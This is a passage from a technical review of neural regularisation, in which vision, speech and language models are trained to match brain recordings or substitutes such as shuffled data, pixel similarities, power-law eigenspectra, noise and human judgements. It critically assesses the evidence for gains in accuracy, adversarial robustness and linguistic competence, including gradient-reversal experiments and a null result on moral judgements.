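This result has several limits. The images were small, and the team used no white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute gradients through the network. The boundary attack usually ran for only 50 steps, compared with 10,000 in the frequency analysis, so the changes it found were probably much larger than necessary to fool the network. The networks were also less robust than the best defences on a public leaderboard. *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization* (2024), a shorter account of the work, reports a slight loss of accuracy on clean CIFAR photographs, though none on handwritten digits. The recordings that the team replaced came from V1, where pixels are more likely to be an adequate substitute than in any later visual area.

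### Random numbers in place of monkey neurons

Pixel similarities still depend on what is in each image. Callie Federer and colleagues had already tried targets that do not, in 2019 experiments described in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*. They matched the first block of CORnet-Z to the responses of 392 neurons in monkey V1 to 270 photographs, using cosine similarities without subtracting the average response. They then repeated the training with three substitutes for the recordings. The first shuffled the responses separately for each neuron, which also broke up any tendency of neurons to respond together. The other two used random numbers, one set with the mean and variance of the V1 data and the other with a mean about ten times higher.

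The real recordings gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only by a small margin over the shuffled ones. Random numbers with V1's mean and variance did somewhat worse than either and still better than no extra term. The team also counted how many of each network's mistakes fell within the right broad class:

| Target for the resemblance term | Errors within the right broad class |
| --- | --- |
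| None | 22.8% |
| Monkey V1 | 23.9% |
| Shuffled monkey V1 | 23.9% |
| Random numbers with V1's mean and variance | 23.7% |
| Random numbers with a higher mean | 22.6% |

Federer and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the responses matter, because random numbers with the wrong mean did not help. However, that control has a flaw. For long lists of independent random numbers with mean μ and variance σ², the cosine similarity of any two lists is close to

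μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With V1's values, μ = 0.495 and σ = 0.582, this is 0.42. With μ = 5 and the same σ it is 0.99, so training toward the target pushes the network to respond almost identically to every photograph, which would hamper any classifier. The failure of this control is weak evidence that V1's statistics are special, since any target with moderately different responses to different photographs might have worked. The team did not search over other means and variances.

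The networks' internal activity supports this simpler reading. The more weight the V1 term had, the more unit activity in the matched layer varied from one photograph to another. Accuracy at first rose with this variation, peaked when the V1 term was about a tenth the size of the task loss, and then fell while the variation kept growing. More varied responses can therefore explain only part of the gain.

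The effect also depended on where the team applied the term. Matching deeper layers to the V1 data, or to recordings from V4 and IT, made the network less accurate than using no term at all. The team suggests several possible reasons, including poorly chosen weights and differences in how the laboratories processed their data.

When the team mislabelled 10% to 50% of the training photographs, networks trained with V1 data were also more accurate than ordinary networks on correctly labelled test photographs. With 10% of the labels wrong, random numbers with V1's mean and variance helped too. The team did not test damaged or adversarial images, so the experiment shows only that networks can improve in accuracy and tolerance of bad labels with little or no information about what the neurons saw. This agrees with what Pirlot and colleagues later found with shuffled data.

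### Copying how variance falls off

Random numbers match only the mean and variance of individual responses. Another substitute copies the 1/n fall-off in variance across a whole population. The variances of the principal components, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the table of how every pair of neurons varies together), and in descending order they form the eigenspectrum. Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 and found that

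λₙ ∝ 1/n^α, with α close to 1 for natural images.

The exponent α determines how many directions the population really uses. For a population with 1,000 components that follows this rule exactly, the shares work out as follows:

| α | Share of variance in the first 10 components | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 473 |
| 2 | 94% | 6 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 2 |

Stringer and colleagues also offered a theory of why α should be near 1. For responses to change smoothly with the image, the eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d), where d is the number of independent ways the images can vary. The limiting exponent is 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.002 for d = 1,000. If the eigenvalues fall more slowly, the minor components have so much variance that a tiny change to the image can alter the response abruptly, which adversarial attacks exploit. If they fall much faster,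 so few useful directions remain that different images become hard to tell apart. On this theory, an exponent just above 1 lets the population represent as much detail as it can while still responding smoothly.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the idea by imposing the 1/n spectrum on artificial networks. For a layer of N units they added the penalty

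(β/N) × Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)],

where γₙ is the target value for component n and β sets the strength. The sum starts at the tenth component, because the mouse data followed the rule only from about there, and the target curve starts from the network's own tenth eigenvalue. An eigenvalue at half its target costs 0.25. One that exceeds its target by half costs 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, because the extra part of the formula punishes a spectrum that falls too slowly.

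The team trained networks to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A network with one layer of 2,000 hidden units became clearly more resistant to the fast gradient sign method and to projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small steps, even though it had seen no adversarial images in training. The team describes this robustness as far below the state of the art.

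In networks with three hidden layers, the results depended on the architecture. Regularising only the last hidden layer did not make a fully connected network more robust, but regularising all three did. In a convolutional network, regularising the last layer was enough. The team also damaged the middle layer of some networks by forcing all its eigenvalues to be equal, so that the spectrum did not fall at all. This made the fully connected network less robust, and restoring a 1/n spectrum in its last layer did not repair it, so a smooth response in the last layer cannot make up for an erratic one in the middle.

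Jacobian regularisation is a purely mathematical method that penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly discourages large reactions to small changes. It protected the networks against adversarial attacks better than the spectral penalty did, although the convolutional network with the spectral penalty did better on random noise. The networks trained with Jacobian regularisation did not have 1/n spectra, so a network can be robust without this property of the brain.

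Nassar and colleagues tried only the exponent found in mice, so they could not tell whether 1 was the best choice. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, compared many. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so they fitted a line to the network's eigenvalues, took its slope as the network's α, and added a loss of

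β × |α − α_target|.

For fully connected networks trained to classify digits, exponents of about 2 to 3 gave more adversarial robustness than the brain's exponent of 1. The exponent mattered as well as the presence of a penalty, since a network trained with the weak penalty was no more robust than an ordinary one when the penalty led to the same exponent, α, as ordinary training. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was most accurate with exponents below 1 but most robust with exponents around 3. For a convolutional network trained to classify digits, no exponent was clearly best for robustness.

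The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect as well as the best value. Nassar and colleagues' single-layer network became more robust as its activity spread over more dimensions, whereas the similar network that Gerum and colleagues trained became more robust as its activity became concentrated in fewer. The networks used different activation functions, and one penalty constrains every eigenvalue from the tenth onwards while the other constrains only the slope of a fitted line. These differences may explain the disagreement, but an effect that can reverse under such changes is a poor basis for a general rule that networks should copy the brain's spectrum.

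Gerum and colleagues suggest that brains may need many dimensions because they handle many kinds of images and tasks, whereas the networks in their study did one narrow task. They also discuss a study in which the best ordinarily trained networks had exponents near 1. Networks that learn a task well may tend to reach that value on their own, yet not benefit from being forced to it.

It is also unclear how general the 1/n spectrum is in brains. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. In human fMRI, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude when all visually responsive voxels are analysed together. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) analyses individual areas in the same public dataset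 separately. Most areas followed a power law reasonably well, but several did not, including high-level areas in the temporal lobe that seem to hold most of their information about images in a limited set of directions. A 1/n penalty on a network's last layers may therefore impose a property that the corresponding brain areas lack.

Even where the brain does follow the rule, robustness may not be the reason. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that a large population can still encode its input reliably when its responses are no longer smooth. They derive the observed power law from a trade-off between the energy that activity uses and the information it carries. On this account, there would be no reason for an artificial network with no penalty on activity to have the same exponent.

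### Sparse connections and positive weights

Sparsity can refer to activity or to connections. A loss for sparse activity typically adds up the sizes of all the units' responses, so every active unit increases the loss. Sparse connectivity means that most weights are zero. Cortex has both, and Dale's law adds the restriction that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all.

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained networks with sparse connections and no negative weights. They used a new learning rule rather than a loss term, so most of the study falls outside neural regularisation. In the hidden layers, the rule strengthens connections between inputs and units that are active together, after subtracting the part of the input that the layer already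 represents. In the output layer, it also tests small random changes to the weights and favours those that reduce the error.

The study is useful here because its control network, trained by ordinary backpropagation, also had no negative weights. In both networks, about 90% of the weights ended up at zero. Yet under PGD attacks on handwritten digits, the control's accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of the network trained with the new rule stayed stable until the attack could change each pixel by a tenth of its range. It also learned better from a single example of each digit, reaching 45–55% accuracy.

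Both networks had sparse, positive weights, but only the one trained with the new rule was robust, so the difference must come from something else about the learning rule. Inoue and colleagues point to the features it learned. Backpropagation strengthened connections near the edges of digits, which are the most useful for telling digits apart, while the new rule captured central strokes that vary less. Because both of their attacks rely on gradients, the new rule may also have made gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network equally resistant to other attacks.

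In networks with one hidden layer trained by backpropagation, forbidding negative weights lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.5% on digits and from 55.3% to 36.3% on CIFAR-10. Without negative weights, a network cannot do the subtraction that lets a unit respond to one pattern and not to a similar one. Brains avoid this problem because they also have inhibitory neurons.

### Noise in place of a loss term

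Methods that train networks to match recordings try to remove the variability of neurons. Other researchers have imitated this variability by adding random noise to a network's activity. They do not change the loss, so this is not neural regularisation, but it tests whether another feature of brains can make networks robust without recordings of responses to particular images.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied a version of ResNet-50 with its first layers replaced by a fixed model of primate V1. The model combines edge-detecting filters with noise fitted to recordings from primates, and it makes the network more robust to adversarial attacks without adversarial training. The team also tested a variant with simple Gaussian noise, matched only to the average size of the original noise. The two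 versions performed similarly on clean and attacked images, so the detailed form of neuronal noise did not matter much.

The team then compared how the noisy network and an adversarially trained one respond to many slightly altered copies of the same image. In the adversarially trained network, the responses to the copies stayed close together from layer to layer. In the noisy network they spread out, but noise had already spread the responses to the clean image over the same region. A small attack therefore produced responses that the later layers had often received for the clean image. But noise can also make responses to different images overlap, so accuracy on clean images falls as robustness rises.

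Noise also protected a network that recognised spoken words from adversarial attacks. The team added Gaussian noise to the output of a model of the inner ear, and an intermediate amount made the network most robust. Adding noise only during training helped somewhat, and keeping it during testing helped more. To check that the noise was not just making the attack's gradients unreliable, the team averaged the gradients over several noisy runs at each step of the attack.

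Neurons in the cortex also tend to vary together, so their noise is correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether such correlations help. They trained a small convolutional network to classify pictures of clothing, then measured how a particular change to the images, such as blur, altered the activity of one layer. They calculated a covariance matrix from these differences and used it to generate noise for that layer, so the noise was strongest in the directions in which the change moved the activity. They then froze the network up to the noisy layer and retrained the rest on clean images, so the later layers learned to ignore those directions.

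The team compared this noise with two simpler kinds that had the same total variance. One varied in amount from unit to unit but had no correlations between units, and the other gave every unit the same amount.

| Change to the test images | Correlated noise | Different amount per unit | Same amount per unit | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPGD (a many-step gradient attack) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
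| Square attack (black-box) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

For blur and rotation, only the correlated noise helped noticeably. But noise shaped by one everyday kind of damage usually gave little protection against another. Noise shaped by one adversarial attack did protect against others, and so did noise shaped by the network's reactions to random pixel changes.

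The structure of this noise came from the artificial network's reactions, not from a brain. Unlike neural regularisation, the method also needs examples of altered images to shape the noise, so the size of its gains is not directly comparable with those from recordings. In a direct comparison under a PGD attack, adversarial training kept accuracy at 74%, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

### Human judgements in place of recordings

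Behaviour also provides information about how people represent images. It is much cheaper to collect than recordings, and it reflects the whole visual system rather than a small sample of neurons. A simple way to use it is to change the training labels. Federer and colleagues describe earlier work by Peterson and colleagues, who trained networks on people's uncertainty about images and found that this improved robustness to unfamiliar test images and adversarial changes.

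Suppose that 80% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 20% call it a dog. The cross-entropy for these mixed labels is

−0.8 ln(p_cat) − 0.2 ln(p_dog).

If an image's label is 80% cat and 20% dog, a network that answers 99% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 0.93, and one that answers 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.50. With the single label "cat", the first network would have the lower loss. A network trained on mixed labels learns which images are ambiguous and which categories people confuse.

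Similarity judgements are closer to the resemblance losses. In a common version, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the two that belong together. If a network's similarities for the three possible pairs are s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃, it assigns the choice of pictures 1 and 2 the probability

exp(s₁₂) / [exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃)],

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the pair that people chose. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the first pair gets a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. Training on such choices shapes the arrangement of images in a layer, as matching a similarity matrix does, but the arrangement comes from what people consider alike.

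In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgements, then used it to fine-tune large pretrained image models. Like a digital twin, the teacher can supply judgements about far more images than people could rate. The fine-tuned models matched people's similarity judgements more closely, both for fine distinctions and for broad ones, such as between living and non-living things. They also generalised better on a range of other tasks and were more robust to unfamiliar kinds of images.

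This is stronger evidence of practical value than most experiments with recordings provide, because the models were modern and already good. But it shares a weakness with those experiments, because the teacher was a large pretrained model and may have passed on useful knowledge that did not come from the human judgements.

### Why matching the brain helped

Improvements in accuracy seem to come mostly from general regularisation, because shuffled responses and even random numbers produced much of the effect. Robustness is harder to explain this way, because shuffled data gave little or none of it in the experiments with monkey V1 and human fMRI. In those experiments, the network needed a target that was correct for each image.

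Pixel similarities, like the recordings, are matched to specific images, so they could explain a robustness gain that disappears with shuffling. This explanation is convincing for mouse V1, because the thresholded pixels gave about the same protection against the same kinds of damage. The mouse similarities may have worked because they were a sharpened copy of the pixel similarities, and some of the sharpening may have come from the digital twin rather than the mouse. The monkey V1 result could have a similar cause, though that experiment trained the network to predict the responses of individual neurons, not similarities between images.

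Pixel similarity is a much less convincing explanation for the fMRI results of Shao and colleagues, in which later visual regions were the best targets. The earliest visual areas follow the pixels most closely, so they should have been the best targets if brain data helped only by passing on pixel similarities. Signal quality may account for part of the ranking, however.

The right substitute for recordings from a later visual area is therefore a target that reflects the meaning of images, such as human similarity judgements. A direct test would train three copies of the same classifier, one on fMRI responses from a high-level region, one on people's judgements of the same photographs and one on thresholded pixel similarities, then attack all three with white-box methods. Using recordings would be justified only if the network trained on fMRI responses were more robust than the other two.

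## Experiments on language and speech models

Most recordings of brains processing language come from fMRI, because neuroscientists seldom place electrodes inside people's brains and other animals can't follow a story. fMRI takes an image about every two seconds, and a reader or listener takes in several words in that time. In one widely used dataset, people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time, at half a second per word, so each image spans four words. The blood-oxygen response that fMRI measures also peaks five to eight seconds after the neurons are active. Researchers therefore train a model to predict each image from roughly the last ten seconds of the story, and they cannot tell which of those words produced which part of the response.

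Training a language or speech model takes far more text or audio than anyone could read or hear in a scanner, so brain-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Researchers usually drop the original task at this stage and train on the brain data alone. Without a task loss, this training can weaken the model's existing abilities, so they have to test for that afterwards.

### A language model and one chapter of a novel

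Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, were among the first to train a language model to predict brain recordings. They used BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden from it, and fMRI data from nine people who had read a *Harry Potter* chapter in the scanner. They added a linear readout that predicted activity in the 50,000 to 60,000 voxels of one person's brain from BERT's summary of the latest 20 words, and trained BERT and the readout together to minimise the squared error. They also had magnetoencephalography (MEG) data from eight readers, with 306 sensors and 20 time points for each word.

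The team tested each model by checking whether its predictions for 20 images not seen in training were closer to the real responses than to the responses from 20 other moments in the chapter. Guessing would succeed half the time. Fine-tuned BERT did better than ordinary BERT with only a fitted readout, especially in areas that process language.

Some of what BERT learned from one person's brain responses also carried over to other people. The team fine-tuned it on the person whose responses were easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted a new readout for each of the others. The frozen model predicted their responses better than ordinary BERT did. Training on MEG before fMRI slightly improved predictions for some people but made no difference or made them worse for others.

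Fine-tuning made little difference to BERT's performance on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The model trained on MEG and then fMRI improved from 61.0% to 65.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 89.0% to 91.7% on a question-and-answer test. Its other scores changed by half a point or less. Schwartz and colleagues claim only that the fine-tuning did no harm. They compared these scores with published results for BERT and did not test a model tuned on scrambled recordings, so the two larger gains could have come from ordinary variation between training runs.

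### Brain-tuning speech models

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) introduced the term brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* and reported clear gains on tasks. Their models take in sound. Earlier research had found that such models predict responses in the brain's language areas mostly through low-level features of speech, such as which sounds follow each other, and hardly through meaning. The team hoped that training on brain responses would add some of the missing meaning.

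The experiments used three models of about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, the part that processes audio. The first two had been trained on about 960 hours of unlabeled audio, and Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. The brain data came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast. Each person heard 6.4 hours of audio, less than 0.7% of the amount used to train Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

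The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the audio into overlapping 16-second windows and pair them with the fMRI images, allowing ten seconds for the delayed response.
2. Keep only the voxels whose noise ceiling is above 0.4, which leaves 30,000 to 50,000 per person, in the auditory cortex and in higher language areas.
3. Average the model's final activity over each window and predict all these voxels with a linear readout.
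4. Adjust the readout and the model's transformer layers to reduce the squared error, and stop when predictions for two stories kept out of training no longer improve.

The team trained a separate model for each person. The readout from the final layer's 768 units to 40,000 voxels has about 31 million weights, a third as many as the model itself. The readout alone could account for much of the fit, so the tests on new stories and other tasks matter more than the training loss.

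On a story that none of the models had trained on, brain-tuning raised the alignment of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with the higher language areas by about 30%. It did not significantly raise Whisper's alignment with those areas, or any model's alignment with the primary auditory areas.

The team also measured how much of the alignment depended on low-level features. They predicted the model's activity from one such feature, subtracted the prediction and measured alignment again. The impact of the feature is

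R = 100 × (B_original − B_residual) / B_original,

where B is the alignment before and after the subtraction. If alignment falls from 0.30 to 0.12, R is 60%. In the higher language areas, brain-tuning lowered R for all three models, including Whisper. Whisper's alignment had therefore changed in kind though not in amount.

The brain-tuned models also did better on five of six tasks: transcribing speech (tested only on Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT), identifying spoken command words, detecting which speech sounds a clip contains, classifying types of sentence, and working out what a speaker wants done, such as setting an alarm. On the sixth, recognising emotion, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse.

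Moussa and colleagues ran more controls than most of the vision experiments did. Besides scrambling the recordings, they replaced them with other targets for the same audio:

| What the model learned to predict | Performance on the tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The person's fMRI responses | Better than the original model on all but emotion |
| fMRI responses in the wrong order | Generally worse than the original model |
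| Hidden parts of the same audio, as in its first training | About the same as the original model |
| Activity of Whisper Medium, a speech model with about 800 million parameters | As good as the original or better, but generally below brain-tuning |
| Activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

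The second and third rows show that the gains came from pairing each moment of the story with the right brain response, not from hearing more stories or fine-tuning on just any brain-like signal. In the last row, Llama 2's activity was a better target than brain responses for those two tasks, and anyone can obtain it by running the model on a transcript, without a scanner or a volunteer.

The team infers from Llama 2's success that these two tasks depend on meaning, and that brain-tuning must therefore have added meaning. This is doubtful, because one task is detecting speech sounds and the other is telling apart three types of sentence that the makers of the test set designed for their phonetic content. It is also possible to tell from a text model's activity which words the speaker said, and the words largely determine the sounds. Both targets may have helped the speech models recognise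 words without adding information about what the words mean.

Two other results are better evidence about meaning. Brain-tuned models improved at working out what the speaker wants. Moussa and colleagues also compared about 2,000 words with synonyms and with similar-sounding words. Speech models usually represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god", but after brain-tuning this bias toward sound over meaning shrank in the late layers. They did not test noisy or adversarial speech, even though training on brain recordings improved image classifiers most in robustness.

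### Training on several people at once

A model tuned on one person may learn that person's peculiarities, and measuring alignment well normally takes hours of scanning for each new participant. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, addressed both problems by training on three people together, each of whom had heard 84 stories, or about 16 hours.

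Brains differ in size and folding, so the team mapped everyone's data onto a standard cortical surface, which gave about 30,000 shared voxels. For each batch of audio, they trained the model to predict each person's responses in turn, taking one training step per person and using one readout for all three. This worked better than averaging people's responses, averaging their losses or giving everyone a separate readout. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Here these were 0.625% of the model's total, and training more weights did not help.

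For people who took no part in the tuning, the new model matched the original model's best alignment with about a fifth of the recordings needed to fit a readout. For someone with 6.4 hours of recordings, that would be little more than one hour. The initial tuning still takes many hours of scanning. A model tuned on a single person needed about twice as much fitting data as the new model. When all the fitting data were available, the new model's alignment was up to 50% higher than the original's.

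The improvement also extended to a different dataset, in which 16 other people heard a 56-minute story, and the model did almost as well there as one tuned on those 16 people. Alignment fell slightly in the auditory cortex, perhaps because the language areas contain many more voxels, so they dominate the loss.

Moussa and Toneva compared three losses: squared error, the correlation loss (here calculated across the voxels of each image), and a combined loss that adds half the squared error to 1 minus the cosine similarity. Suppose three voxels respond with 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, which is the right pattern but twice as large. The correlation loss is 0, the squared errors add up to 14, and the combined loss is 7. With up to six hours of tuning data, the correlation loss gave the best alignment. With more data, alignment levelled off for the correlation and combined losses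 but kept improving for squared error. The best choice of loss may therefore depend on the size of the dataset.

The correlation loss came from *BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), which used LoRA to tune a speech model on one person's fMRI data. According to Moussa and Toneva, this improved alignment for that person and for another whose data was not used in training.

Moussa and Toneva tested practical performance only on the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks. Performance on both improved as the tuning data grew. With all the data, the brain-tuned model caught up with one trained to predict Llama 2's activity, but did not clearly overtake it. Training on Llama 2's activity also raised brain alignment, but by less than brain-tuning did, and the gain levelled off sooner. Brain-tuning is therefore useful to neuroscientists who want a better model of the brain, but engineers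 could have got the same results on these two tasks by training on a text model's activity.

In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tuned language models on brain recordings from bilingual people reading stories. Bilingual people seem to use one system of meaning for both their languages, so the team asked whether this tuning would improve a model in several languages. Merlin and Toneva, whose own experiment comes next, cite the study as evidence that brain data can improve a language model's task performance.

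### Removing what predicts the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether making a language model less like the brain hurts it, as it should if making a model more like the brain helps. They trained "brain-misaligned" models to be bad at predicting brain activity while staying good at predicting words.

Their method, gradient reversal, sets a readout against the model it reads from. The readout learns to predict the voxels as well as it can. The model's own weights move in the direction that makes the readout's job harder. Writing φ for the readout's weights, θ for the model's and η for the step size, each step is in essence

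φ ← φ − η × 10 × ∂L_brain/∂φ

θ ← θ − η × (0.1 × ∂L_words/∂θ − 10 × ∂L_brain/∂θ).

L_words is the usual word-prediction loss. The minus sign inside the brackets is the reversal. Without it, this would be ordinary brain-tuning with a task loss.

The brain loss is −r², averaged over voxels, where r is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Without the square, the model could improve its objective by lowering r from 0.2 to −0.2 without hiding any information from the readout, because flipping the signs of the readout's weights would restore the prediction. With the square, the model maximizes the readout's loss by bringing r to 0, where the readout predicts nothing.

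The team applied this to BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They used the *Harry Potter* recordings from eight people and recordings of six people reading 11 *Moth Radio Hour* stories, which gave six combinations of model and dataset. The control models, which the team calls brain-preserving, went through the same procedure, including the reversal, but with the fMRI images in scrambled order. They were therefore trained on the same text with the same two losses, but received no usable information about how a brain responds to that text.

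The comparison makes sense only if a misaligned model predicts the brain significantly worse than its control and predicts words about equally well. Merlin and Toneva excluded participants for whom these conditions did not both hold. This left six of the eight participants for BERT and *Harry Potter*. For GPT-2 and the *Moth* stories, brain alignment fell significantly for only three of six. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because one caption reports eight participants for the six-person dataset.

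Leaving these participants out is reasonable, because a model that never lost its alignment cannot be used to study the effects of losing it. But the remaining comparisons may over-represent the models that the training changed most, which are also the most likely to have been damaged in other ways. The check on word prediction is meant to catch such damage, but it requires only that the team found no significant difference, and a small test can easily miss a real one.

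To measure linguistic ability, the team used more than 200 datasets from the Holmes benchmark. In each, a classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict a property of language, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or whether a noun refers to something living. The team trained each classifier six times and counted a win whenever one model's scores were significantly higher than the other's. A small but reliable difference therefore counts as much as a large one.

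Overall, the controls won significantly more often than the misaligned models. The individual combinations were less uniform:

| Model and recordings | Controls against misaligned models | Brain-tuned models against the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Controls better, in all five areas of language | No overall advantage reported |
| BERT, *Moth* | Controls better, mainly in meaning and grammar | Brain-tuned better |
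| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Controls ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | No overall advantage reported |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | Brain-tuned better |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Controls better, mainly in meaning and grammar | Brain-tuned better |
| Llama, *Moth* | Controls better, mainly in grammar and word forms | Brain-tuned better |

Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistent GPT-2 result to the weaker effect of the removal on that model. This explanation fits their hypothesis, but it also means that one of the six combinations hardly tests it.

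The right-hand column shows a third kind of model, which the team trained towards the brain by removing the reversal. This brain-tuned model beat the scrambled control in every combination. But the control, unlike the brain-tuned model, was trained with the reversal, so some of the gap could come from harm the reversal did to the control. A fairer control would be a model tuned on scrambled images without the reversal.

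The original model, with no further training, is a harder baseline to beat. The brain-tuned models were significantly better overall in four of the six combinations, but Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that the original model remained stronger in some. The brain-tuned models had also been trained further to predict words in the stories, so the brain recordings may not account for all of the improvement.

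### Does a language model need to resemble the brain?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic competence. The experiment supports a weaker claim.

A voxel may respond more strongly when a passage contains more verbs of movement. To make this voxel unpredictable, the model has to remove any information about those verbs that a linear readout can use. A classifier trained to decode verb meanings from the model's activity will then do worse. It would also do worse if a researcher counted the verbs by hand and used gradient reversal to make the count unpredictable. In both cases the model would lose the ability because it had lost information about verbs, and the brain recordings would have served only to identify that information, by a method more laborious than counting.

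Brain responses to a story depend on many ordinary properties of language, so this problem is probably widespread. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on datasets about social situations and the physical world, with no brain data, improved its prediction of MEG responses. Llama 2's activity had a similar effect on speech models. If teaching a model ordinary knowledge raises its brain alignment, removing that alignment probably also removes some of the knowledge.

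The scrambled control does not rule this out. A text predicts the scrambled image paired with it only by chance, so the reversal has nothing systematic to remove from the control model. The experiment therefore compares a model that lost useful information with one that lost little or none. It shows that the information that predicts brain responses is useful for language, but not that a model has to represent this information as a brain does. Even the first result was not guaranteed, since the readout might have relied on features that no linguistic test needs.

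The success condition counts somewhat against the stronger claim. The misaligned models that the team kept were about as good as their controls at predicting words in new passages, the task these models were originally trained on. A model can apparently lose much of its alignment and still predict words well. The lost information may matter little for this task, or it may still be present in a form that neither the readout nor the classifiers can easily decode.

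A better control would reverse the gradient against a target that carries linguistic information but does not come from a brain. A researcher could take an unrelated language model's activity on the same stories, combine it into as many channels as there are voxels, and blur it over several seconds as blood flow does. They would then add noise until the model under study predicted these artificial voxels exactly as well as the real ones. If removing the artificial target did as much damage as removing the real responses, the loss of linguistic information would explain the result. If it did less, something specific to brains would matter.

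Another option is to subtract from the recordings everything predictable from known properties of the text, such as word frequency, grammar and topic, and reverse the gradient against what remains. This is easier to carry out but harder to interpret, because the list of properties will never be complete. If competence still fell, the cause could be a property the researchers had missed.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disables parts of multilingual models and measures how well the damaged models predict the fMRI responses of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to stories. This reverses the approach of removing alignment and testing language. It can show which parts of a model its alignment depends on, but not whether its language ability depends on that alignment, since damage to a part that handles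 grammar could lower both without either decline causing the other.

### Larger models and moral judgements

All the brain-tuned models whose sizes appear here are small. The speech models have about 90 million parameters and the largest text model about a billion, while Llama 2, which supplied the rival targets, has seven billion. Moussa and colleagues found that, with the amount of brain data held constant, the gain on tasks shrank as the speech model grew. It also shrank when they used less brain data. Larger models may already have most of the information the recordings can provide, or they may need more recordings to benefit. But Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model that Merlin and Toneva tuned, beat its original version on both datasets. They counted wins, so the result is little evidence of how large the gain was. The study of disabled parts uses models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen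 families, but does not train them on recordings.

The moral judgement experiment mentioned earlier, which had a null result, is the only one of these experiments that concerns behaviour relevant to safety. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was. Some of the actions were harmful and others violated purity, and some were accidental. The team fine-tuned four text models with 108 million to 864 million parameters on these recordings, on the common-sense part of a moral test called ETHICS, or on both.

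Adding the fMRI recordings did not reliably improve accuracy on ETHICS. On the ordinary test set, RoBERTa-large averaged 79.0% when trained on ETHICS alone and 80.6% when trained on the recordings as well. DeBERTa, the largest model, averaged 64.1% without the recordings and 52.9% with them. Accuracy varied so much between runs that neither difference is strong evidence that the recordings helped or hurt.

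The training did not make the models more like the brain either. DeBERTa's predictions had an average correlation of 0.271 with the measured responses before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data. RoBERTa's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models also predicted responses in regions associated with language, moral reasoning and thinking about other minds no better than in visual regions, which the team included as a control.

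Since the fine-tuning never raised brain alignment, Karpov and colleagues could not test whether a more brain-like model makes better moral judgements. Even a positive result would not have shown that the model behaves more ethically, because ETHICS measures how a model classifies descriptions of other people's actions, and a model can label an action as wrong and still take it.

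## Whether brain-like constraints make networks easier to interpret

Ordinary training rewards right answers and does nothing to keep a network's workings simple enough for a person to follow. A brain-like constraint might help in four ways, each with its own test:

- Each unit might respond to only one thing. To test this, researchers list the variables that describe the inputs, such as an object's colour and size, and measure how much each unit's activity reveals about each of them.
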